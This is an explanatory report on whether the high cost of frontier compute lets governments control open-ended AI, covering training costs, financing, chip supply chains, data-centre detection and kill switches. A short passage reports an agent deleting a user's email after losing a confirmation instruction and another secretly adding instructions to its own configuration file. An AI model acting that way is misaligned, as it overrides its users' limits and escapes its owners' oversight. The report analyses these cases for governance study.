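# Whether cost makes frontier AI governable: large compute clusters, worldwide limits, shared computing networks and kill switches

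## Open-ended AI, computing power and the argument from cost

An open-ended AI system keeps producing new results, skills or designs with no fixed endpoint. It is usually compared to biological evolution, which has produced new kinds of organisms for billions of years without a set target. Artificial life researchers, who study lifelike processes in software, have tried for decades to create something similar on computers. Much of the current work starts instead from large language models. Developing a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only some states and large corporations can afford.

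That expense may help AI governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. If only a few organisations can build the most capable systems, and they need huge data centres to do it, governments know whom to watch. Several proposals for international control of AI rest on this idea. Whether it works, and for how long, depends first on what an open-ended system is and why checking its products one at a time may not be enough.

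### What makes a system open-ended

The term was vague for a long time. A team at Google DeepMind, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave it a definition that someone could in principle test. It involves a system, which puts out a sequence of artifacts (game strategies, proofs, designs, whatever the system makes), and an observer, who watches them arrive and tries to predict the later ones. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact number $T$ after seeing only the first $t$ artifacts, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions. One is novelty:

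$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any future artifact, and a still later one will turn up that is harder to predict. The other condition is learnability:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\ \text{with}\ t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

That is, seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

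Hughes and colleagues use a television set to show that neither condition is enough alone. If the screen shows only static, the observer soon learns what static looks like, and after that nothing gets more surprising. If somebody keeps switching at random between unrelated channels, the surprises continue, but the earlier channels don't help the observer guess the next one.

A program called POET passes both tests, at least for a while. It invents obstacle courses and trains simulated agents to cross them. It mutates the courses, looking for ones that only some agents can cross, and occasionally moves an agent from one course to another. The mutations provide novelty, and because each one is small, a course's ancestry is a good guide to its current form, which provides learnability. Some agents solve courses that direct training on those courses could not, because they trained on other courses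 first. POET stops producing novelty once its agents can handle every terrain the program can express.

Open-endedness can have a time limit. Google DeepMind's AdA agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, but the novelty began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues would call AdA open-ended over a horizon of roughly one month.

Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft could be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which would learn nothing from the designs, or for a vastly more knowledgeable alien, which would find nothing new in them. Hughes and colleagues give human observers priority, partly for safety reasons. But if a system's products become too complicated to learn from, it stops being open-ended for people, even if it keeps producing them. A regulator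 using this definition would then no longer cover a system that its supervisors can't keep up with, which is when they would most want it covered.

The designers of a task-bounded system, such as a spam filter, write down an objective, train the filter to meet it, and test it on mail like the mail it will handle. A year later, the filter is still doing the same task. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) called this approach directed search. They contrasted it with open-ended search, in which the designer sets only the incentives and the environment, then waits to see what emerges. They compared the designer's position to that of "the regulator of an economy" rather than a product designer. Their cautionary example is evolution, which rewarded survival and reproduction, not intelligence specifically, yet produced intelligent creatures that invented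 birth control. They admitted that whether anyone can steer such a process without destroying its creativity was an open question, and they offered few confident recommendations.

An AI system can be open-ended without being general. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, kept finding strategies that experts hadn't foreseen and could learn from, but it only ever played Go. The large general-purpose models of 2024 covered an enormous range of subjects but were not open-ended. They had learned from a fixed body of data, so an observer who had fully modelled that data would eventually stop being surprised. Hughes and colleagues argue for combining the two approaches by putting a large model inside a search process that never settles on a final result. The model would propose variations and judge which ones people would find interesting. Using a large model is what would make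 such a system expensive.

### Why a passed safety check can expire

Safety testing mostly takes a sample of what a system does and treats the sample as representative. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the definition above and use it to show where this breaks. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that an observer, knowing what there is to know at time $t$, expects from artifact $A$, and let $\epsilon$ be the most harm anyone is willing to accept. Certification fails over time if

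$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon$$

An inspector can correctly pass one output, and a later output can still exceed the limit. On a literal reading of the formula, the inspector's estimate at time $t$ already puts the later output over the limit. In practice, nobody can inspect that output at time $t$ because it doesn't exist yet.

Novelty guarantees surprise but not harm, since a program could go on inventing harmless theorems for ever. Sheth and colleagues make a similar point about a parallel formula for alignment (whether a system's behaviour fits human values), which they note does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. The formula describes a failure that can happen, but not how often it happens. Novelty does, however, remove the inspector's reason for believing that today's sample represents next year's output.

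Real-world evidence is thin because fully open-ended systems are "not yet widely deployed", as Sheth and colleagues point out. They rely on what they call precursors, mostly press and company accounts of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own accounts and files. In one case, a user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed the record and lost that instruction, and the agent started deleting the user's email. The user could not stop it remotely. In another case, the agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The configuration case is more relevant to open-ended AI, because the agent changed itself after its owner had approved it, whereas an ordinary program could also lose an instruction.

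Surveys from autumn 2026 reach a similar view by different routes. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that "pointwise safety" is insufficient for agents that update their own memory, tools or weights, because something harmless in one interaction may return later with more reach or authority. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), robot-safety standards have the same gap, which arises because they assume a machine's behaviour is fixed before it leaves the factory and provide no clear way to recertify one that changes afterwards. The survey treats each update, rather than each action, as needing approval. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that removing the source of a bad update may not undo its effects, which may persist in skills, workflows or whole successor systems.

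If all this is right, approving a release provides little control over an open-ended project. Someone must also be able to decide which changes the project may keep and how long it may run, and to stop it if necessary. Sheth and colleagues therefore want evaluators to adversarially test the entire process, not just a frozen model, and operators to be able to abort a run that is heading towards a harmful outcome. They also report a sceptical view that such systems are inherently hard to constrain and that safety measures will either fail or remove what made them useful. In response, they call for early analysis of the risks but don't propose blanket restrictions on open-ended research.

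Ways to control an AI project could include rules for its staff or liability for its owners. Controlling its hardware has attracted the most interest, because AI has to run on physical machines.

### Compute and its vocabulary

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI. People can email data and algorithms across borders, but compute consists of machines, in particular AI chips, which are processors specialised for AI work. A cluster is a set of these chips connected by a fast network so that they can work together on one task.

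Training is the computation that produces a model's weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, and running it to get answers is called inference. Models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download are called open-weight models. A frontier project is an effort to train or extend systems that are at least as capable as the best of the day.

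The standard measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. The largest runs probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the law-firm blog Inside Privacy's summary of that scientific review. A single chip performing $10^{15}$ operations a second without pausing would need $10^{11}$ seconds, or about 3,200 years, to do that many. Ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days, and longer in reality because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Frontier training therefore takes place on clusters.

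A single answer from a finished model costs a tiny fraction of this. But the answers add up, and Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference. Open-ended search can use especially large amounts of it. FunSearch, a program that evolves computer code with the help of a language model, needed about a million iterations to find one useful new method for packing items into bins. Sheth and colleagues cite this as an example of large spending for an uncertain return. Some agents also improve by rewriting their memory or library of skills, which requires no new training run, so a rule that counts only training FLOP would not capture their improvement.

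### The argument from cost

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes the case most plainly. Frontier AI depends on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure", so international governance can concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies in the world. Laid out in steps, and extended to open-ended systems, the argument runs:

1. Frontier AI systems, and the open-ended systems that people build on them, need very large clusters.
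2. Only a few states and corporations can pay for such clusters.
3. Large clusters are visible, and governments or suppliers can withhold the chips that go into them.
4. Therefore governments can govern these systems by governing a few actors.

Premise 1 fails if capability stops depending on scale. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if larger runs stopped improving performance, if algorithms improved a great deal, or if developers learned to train one model across many scattered sites. Sastry and colleagues add that small, specialised models can also be dangerous. The premise can also partly fail. Frontier training might still need giant clusters while someone downloads an open-weight model and builds an open-ended system around it for comparatively little money.

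A June 2025 forum post, *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026*, counted only five companies that had frontier training compute and were also trying to build human-level general AI. But as development gets cheaper, more groups can reproduce existing capabilities, while the biggest spenders can push further ahead, as Heim and Pilz argue in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Premise 2 could therefore be true of this year's best system and false of one that was the best a few years ago. How much that matters depends on whether the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else or in reaching some fixed level of ability.

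Premise 3 claims both that clusters can be found and that they can be cut off from chips. Owners might hide a cluster or split it into pieces too small to notice. Even if everyone knows where a cluster is, smugglers might bring in chips or the country might make its own.

The argument's last step can fail even if every premise is true. A few actors are easier to find than many, but they might be the states that would have to enforce the rules, or companies that those states don't want to slow down. Control over a training run also doesn't extend to the weights once someone has published or stolen them.

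Some of these failures would do more damage than others. If premise 1 is false, the other two no longer matter even if they are true, because the dangerous work would be happening elsewhere. If only premise 2 is false, regulators would have more cluster owners to oversee, but the owners would still be visible and the work would be of a familiar kind. If only premise 3 is false, no one could check the promises of those involved, even though their identities would be known.

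Three proposals build on the argument from cost. Under worldwide limits, states would agree to forbid training above a certain size or allow it only under set conditions. In shared computing networks, several countries would jointly own or govern computing capacity at one or more sites. Kill switches are technical and legal arrangements for slowing, suspending or shutting down an AI system. They are rarely a single button, and they require someone to know which machines the system is running on.

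## What frontier training costs and who can pay

To price a training run, start with the number of operations it needs and divide by the number that one chip usefully performs each second. Dividing again by 3,600 turns chip-seconds into chip-hours, and multiplying by the price of a chip-hour gives the cost:

$$\text{cost}=\frac{\text{training FLOP}}{\text{useful FLOP per second per chip}\times 3600}\times\text{price per chip-hour}$$

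Because of the time a chip spends waiting for data, its useful speed is well below its advertised peak.

As an illustration, take a run of $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. That is about the size of the largest training run known, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI. The model was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI). Suppose each chip manages $4\times10^{14}$ useful FLOP per second:

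$$\frac{5\times10^{26}}{4\times10^{14}\times 3600}\approx 350\ \text{million chip-hours}$$

At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $700 million, and 100,000 chips would finish it in 145 days. The inputs are round numbers to show the method, and the result is not an estimate of what Grok 4 cost.

The estimated cost depends heavily on the inputs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) applies the same formula to Chinese developers. It assumes a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, useful work at 15–35% of that peak for the main stages of training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Across those ranges, the illustrative run costs between $600 million and $2.8 billion. The upper figure is probably too high for a well-equipped American lab, because the 15–35% range is for the Nvidia H800, which has slower memory and networking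 than the H100.

Fewer chips could do the same work for the same money, but more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and finishing the illustrative run in that time takes more than 50,000 chips.

It makes more sense to price an open-ended run by time. At $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day, or about $1.75 billion a year. A search process that needs only 1,000 chips costs about $17.5 million a year, which many organisations could afford.

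### Three prices for one model

People quote three very different figures as "the cost" of a model. The amortised cost of the final training run is the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up, usually with electricity added. The capital cost is the price of the whole cluster. The programme cost covers all spending on the model, including staff and failed experiments.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated all three. For the amortised cost, they assumed that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year, because better chips keep arriving. Their approximation, before electricity, is

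$$\text{amortised cost}\approx\text{value per chip at the start}\times\frac{\text{chip-hours}}{8760}\times 0.32$$

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss at the start of the run.

For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, this came to $40 million, including electricity. Buying the hardware cost about $800 million. OpenAI's cloud provider could use that hardware again afterwards, so the lower figure applies to a developer that already has a cluster and is considering another run. A newcomer has to spend closer to the higher figure or persuade a cloud company to rent out a cluster.

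Developing GPT-4 used up about $90 million of hardware value, excluding staff costs. Cottier and colleagues studied the full development cost of four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B). Research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29–49% of the total, computing hardware for 47–64% and energy for only 2–6%. The staff figures are uncertain. For Gemini Ultra, for example, Google listed 941 contributors, and the researchers had to guess how much time each had spent on it.

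Cottier and colleagues estimated that the amortised cost of frontier training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. When they used cloud rental prices instead, costs were about twice as high but grew at nearly the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the 2.4 trend continued, they expected the most expensive publicly announced model to cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

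It is hard to say whether that has happened, because most closed models of 2026 (those whose developers don't release the weights) have no published compute estimate. Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's database, finds that the cost of a frontier run grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, while growth of 2.4 times a year would have raised it about eighteenfold. But the database includes only models for which someone has made an estimate, so the shortfall may be due more to developers withholding information than to their limiting spending.

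Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a faster growth rate for training costs, 3.5 times a year. This roughly fits its other trends, since dividing the growth in training compute (5 times a year since 2020) by the growth in chip performance per dollar (1.49 times a year since 2023) gives about 3.4. A fitted trend doesn't show what a particular 2026 model cost.

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion research and development (R&D) compute budget in 2024. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they went public in Hong Kong. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Total R&D compute spending was therefore roughly four to ten times the cost of the final runs. Cottier and colleagues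 had assumed a multiple of 1.2 to 4, but their figure covers the development of a single model, whereas a company's R&D budget also includes basic research.

The same shares give a rough estimate for 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use. If Anthropic divided that amount as those three companies did, its final runs would have cost $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion in total. It may well have divided it differently, and we can't work out the size of any single run from the total.

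### Buying computing power by the gigawatt

The largest developers now plan their computing capacity in gigawatts of power. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The Information reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion.

Epoch AI's figure comes from a model of a hypothetical American site that uses one type of Nvidia server and draws all its power from the grid. With capital costs spread over the equipment's life, the modelled site costs $8.5 billion a year. The total rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion a year in the model, so the total depends far more on how quickly the chips become obsolete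 than on the price of power.

The largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch AI rates as equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If the entire site could work on one task at the efficiency in the illustration, it would finish the largest known training run in under ten days. In 145 days it could perform about $7.5\times10^{27}$ operations, fifteen times as many. No published estimate for any model comes near that figure, but the hardware to attempt such a run exists. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028.

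OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and OpenAI forecasts internally that it will reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle build most of the data centres. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that their combined capital spending would overtake the cash coming in from their operations in the third quarter.

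Longer-term commitments are larger and harder to add up. Anthropic's amended stock-market filing lists $895.4 billion of compute commitments, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Earlier outside estimates were $518 billion and $807 billion. These estimates differ partly because some of the deals are firm and others only potential, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Much of the spending is also many years away, so the total does not represent money that Anthropic has today.

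### How a company builds more than it can afford

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure while earning less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the investment, most of which other companies borrowed.

The chips and the buildings have separate financing. Investors committed $34.5 billion for the chips to a company that exists only for this deal. It buys systems built around TPUs, Google's AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors have a claim on the equipment. Broadcom, which profits when more of these systems go into use, covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit. Five building projects borrowed another $15.2 billion against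 future rent, with partial guarantees from Google.

Investors wanted 8.5% interest on the $4.5 billion of chip debt that Broadcom does not guarantee, against 5.75% on most of the debt that it does. That gap overstates the value of the guarantee, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. Still, some investors were willing to take the risk on Anthropic itself. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The Information argues instead that capital is becoming the main bottleneck, citing projections that data centres will need nearly $7 trillion by 2030. They can both be right if Epoch AI's conclusion applies to a leading developer with strong suppliers behind it and The Information's applies to the industry as a whole. The leading developer matters more for governance, and in this case the cost of borrowing did not stop Anthropic.

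### Counting those who can pay

Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025 show how much compute each of them used, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Main source of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from cloud companies |
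| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's own fleet |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX's own data centres |

The table covers only the five companies Epoch AI chose, so it may omit others that could afford a frontier run. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are also candidates because they own enough computing capacity or can borrow enough to build it. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, secured a $30 billion loan in September 2026 as its AI spending grew, according to The Information. Most other Chinese developers are far poorer. The country's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. A reasonable estimate is that five companies clearly pay for frontier training now and perhaps five more could.

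A developer can pay for compute without owning it. Cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI business. A regulator could therefore approach either the developer or the owner, and would need to know which of them controls a particular cluster.

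The United States and China are far ahead of other countries in AI computing power. In Epoch AI's 2025 data on AI supercomputers, summarised by Human Progress, about 75% of the computing power was in the US and 15% in China. These shares show where the machines are located, but they are a poor guide to public budgets because companies owned about 80% of the total, up from 40% in 2019.

Other rich countries could afford a frontier-sized site, but keeping up with the leaders would be much harder. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts of AI data centres would take about 25% of Japan's power generation capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's, though such countries could still build a few gigawatt-scale sites. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that small and middle powers can realistically control how they run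 and use AI models, but can't train new ones at the leaders' pace.

Governments can pay in several ways. A government can buy its own cluster, which gives it the most control, but it then pays the full cost. It can subsidise private builders, often through tax breaks. For example, most American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and many large sites also pay less property tax. A government can also buy a stake in a developer or data-centre company, directly or through a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). That may bring profits and some influence, but the machines may be in another country.

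Money does not guarantee access either. In September 2026, The Information reported that G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, was considering American ownership to protect its supply of AI chips. Customers who rent finished models can also lose access. In June 2026, the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including customers in allied countries.

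### Whether the barrier is natural

The cost of training a frontier model depends on current methods, the chip market and investors' expectations, whereas physics fixes the speed a rocket needs to reach orbit. Training methods keep improving, so any fixed level of capability takes fewer operations and gets cheaper over time. The price of a chip-hour also changes with the market. Chip performance per dollar barely changed up to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over. Memory alone has grown from 52% to 63% of the cost of AI chip components since early 2024. Developers can only order chips on this scale because investors believe that they will earn the money back.

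Many of those bets have paid off so far. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as in the first half of 2025. In the second quarter, it earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute, up from 40 cents in early 2025. At the end of June, it held more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year, according to You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

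Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes the cycle behind these figures: compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and customers' payments finance the next generation of infrastructure. This raises the barrier for newcomers and makes it easier for established companies to pay. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, projected that frontier runs could reach about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by the late 2020s or early 2030s with private funding alone, and that rising costs might leave an oligopoly at the frontier.

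The cycle could break. Anthropic's revenue grew by a factor of about 2.5 between the first and second quarters of 2026, but by a factor of less than 1.5 between the second and third, to $17 billion. The company also returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice the company's annualised second-quarter revenue.

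A crash would probably slow the construction of new clusters, but the existing chips would remain. Under the Broadcom agreement, a default by Anthropic could lead to a sale of the equipment, and cheap second-hand chips would lower the cost of entry for others. If cost is what limits the number of frontier developers, that number is likely to change with the credit market.

For now, the expense keeps newcomers away from the frontier. Epoch AI points out that even a company that knew all of a rival's methods would need perhaps three months to train its own version, while the leaders moved further ahead. MiniMax's entire R&D compute budget of $141 million would pay for a fifth of the illustrative run. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 would pay for about seventy such runs, though much of that money goes on serving customers. Cost filters developers by wealth and by how much they want to build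 these systems, and neither indicates that a developer will be careful.

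## Why large clusters can be found, counted and denied

A government that wants to restrict frontier training has to find the machines and keep chips away from the wrong people. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make computing hardware suited to both tasks. Large clusters are detectable because they occupy big industrial sites. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can stop others from using it. They are also quantifiable, since people can count them and measure their speed. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, and at several steps only one or a few companies can do the work.

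Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and rate the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and talent) no higher than "medium" on any of them. The ratings are their judgements, but the physical reasons behind them are easy to check.

### What makes a large cluster visible

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. A cluster therefore needs a big power supply and cooling system, and both usually take up space outdoors. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described clusters that drew dozens of megawatts. On 27 November 2026, Epoch AI put Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts for the computing equipment alone.

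Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the organisation locates such sites from public sources. Researchers start with news reports, company announcements and satellite images of newly cleared land. They then look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The generators usually burn diesel, so the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, and many American local governments put these permits online. A permit application can include the number of generators, the owner's name and blueprints.

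The cooling equipment also indicates how much computing goes on inside:

$$\text{IT power}=\frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit}\times\text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment draws, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A calculation from the water flow listed in a permit gives almost the same figure. Epoch AI believes its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

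These estimates can also be badly wrong. The researchers once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Estimating a site's computing capacity from its power requires knowing which chips it uses. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has about 170 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts and the equivalent of about a million H100s. The Texas site has roughly 2.6 times as much computing capacity per megawatt because its chips are better. When Epoch AI can't find out which chips are in a building, it infers the type from what the owner has been acquiring. A regulator with access to purchase records would not need to infer it.

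Outsiders have located a growing share of the world's AI computing this way. Epoch AI's database began with 13 American sites that held about 15% of the total, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026, it covered an estimated 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The list published a week earlier had 96 sites.

So Epoch AI's list misses roughly half of the world's AI computing capacity. Most of the missing capacity is probably not secret, because Epoch AI leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, gives priority to large ones and covers the United States better than anywhere else. Sites below 100 megawatts often attract little attention, though together they may hold a lot of chips. A government could also demand power companies' and builders' records, which Epoch AI never sees. But Sastry and colleagues accept that an owner might conceal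 a site, and nobody can tell from a database of known sites how many have been missed.

The figures also change quickly. Epoch AI's list of 27 November put SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in second place at 946 megawatts, while another edition put it first at 1,246. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A regulator who spots the cleared land has time to ask questions before the chips arrive, but little time to negotiate a treaty.

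The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements, and as one possible way to monitor future agreements. The images are much better for finding a building than for learning what happens inside it. AI companies often keep their rental deals secret, so outsiders may not even know who is using a site. A training run and a busy chatbot service both produce heat, and an open-ended search that used a small part of a large site would be very hard to identify from above.

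### Counting chips and setting a limit

Chips of the same model are nearly identical, and their makers publish the specifications. A regulator can therefore add up a cluster's computing capacity, though nobody could add up its engineers' talent the same way.

American export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP). It is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

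$$1{,}979\times 8\approx 15{,}800\ \text{TPP}$$

In November 2026, the US government set a limit of 12 million TPP on the computing power that a data centre may provide to Chinese companies before its chip suppliers need a licence. At 15,800 TPP per H100, that is about 760 chips, close to the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

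This is a very low limit by frontier standards. At the useful speed assumed in the earlier cost illustration, 750 chips would need about 53 years to complete a run of $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. A regulator can set a limit this low and still identify fairly precisely who exceeds it, but it may not have the resources to deal with all of them, since many will have nothing to do with frontier training.

Sales figures give a rough total for the world's AI chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents across chips from five companies, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI relied on financial reports and analysts' estimates because exact sales are often confidential. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry of AI chips, which would replace such estimates with records of individual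 chips and their owners.

### Who can cut off the supply

While one developer is using a chip's computing power, nobody else can use it, and whoever has the chip can disconnect it. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, a method of encryption that anyone with a copy could pass on.

Many AI developers rent their chips, so a government can order a cloud company to cut off a customer. The government can also act much earlier, while companies are still making the chips.

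**Lithography machines** use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Other machines might be able to produce high-end chips, but far less efficiently.

**Fabrication.** TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020, it had about 90% of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre class and below, and Samsung had the rest. Chinese factories can also make AI chips, but on older processes.

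**High-bandwidth memory.** AI processors need stacks of very fast memory beside them, or they sit idle waiting for data. Three companies dominate the market: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Chinese production is starting to grow.

**Chip design.** Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei are the five designers in Epoch AI's January count. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at over 90%. That market excludes the specialised chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

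**Cloud computing.** A few large providers dominate this step, among them Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

New suppliers would struggle to enter at most of these steps, and existing ones can't expand quickly. That gives governments time to act, but the companies are in several countries, so no government controls the entire chain. The United States comes closest because it claims authority over many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

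The November 2026 US rule also makes factories do some of the checking. Chipmakers and packaging companies need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Because there are so few advanced factories, the rule affects designers worldwide. Companies based in Israel, an American ally, can't qualify as "authorized", and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those the US has not already approved.

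### The comparison with uranium

Belfield's phrase "an IAEA for AI" refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium in an appendix. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that a uranium bomb needs, and raising that share usually takes thousands of centrifuges, just as frontier training takes thousands of chips. In both cases, knowledge spreads more easily than equipment, so controlling the equipment makes sense.

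Chips may even be easier to control at the source than uranium. Many countries have uranium, and several can build centrifuges, but only one company makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Chips also become outdated within years, whereas enriched uranium stays usable for decades. A country cut off from new chips falls further behind each year, as long as other countries' chips keep improving.

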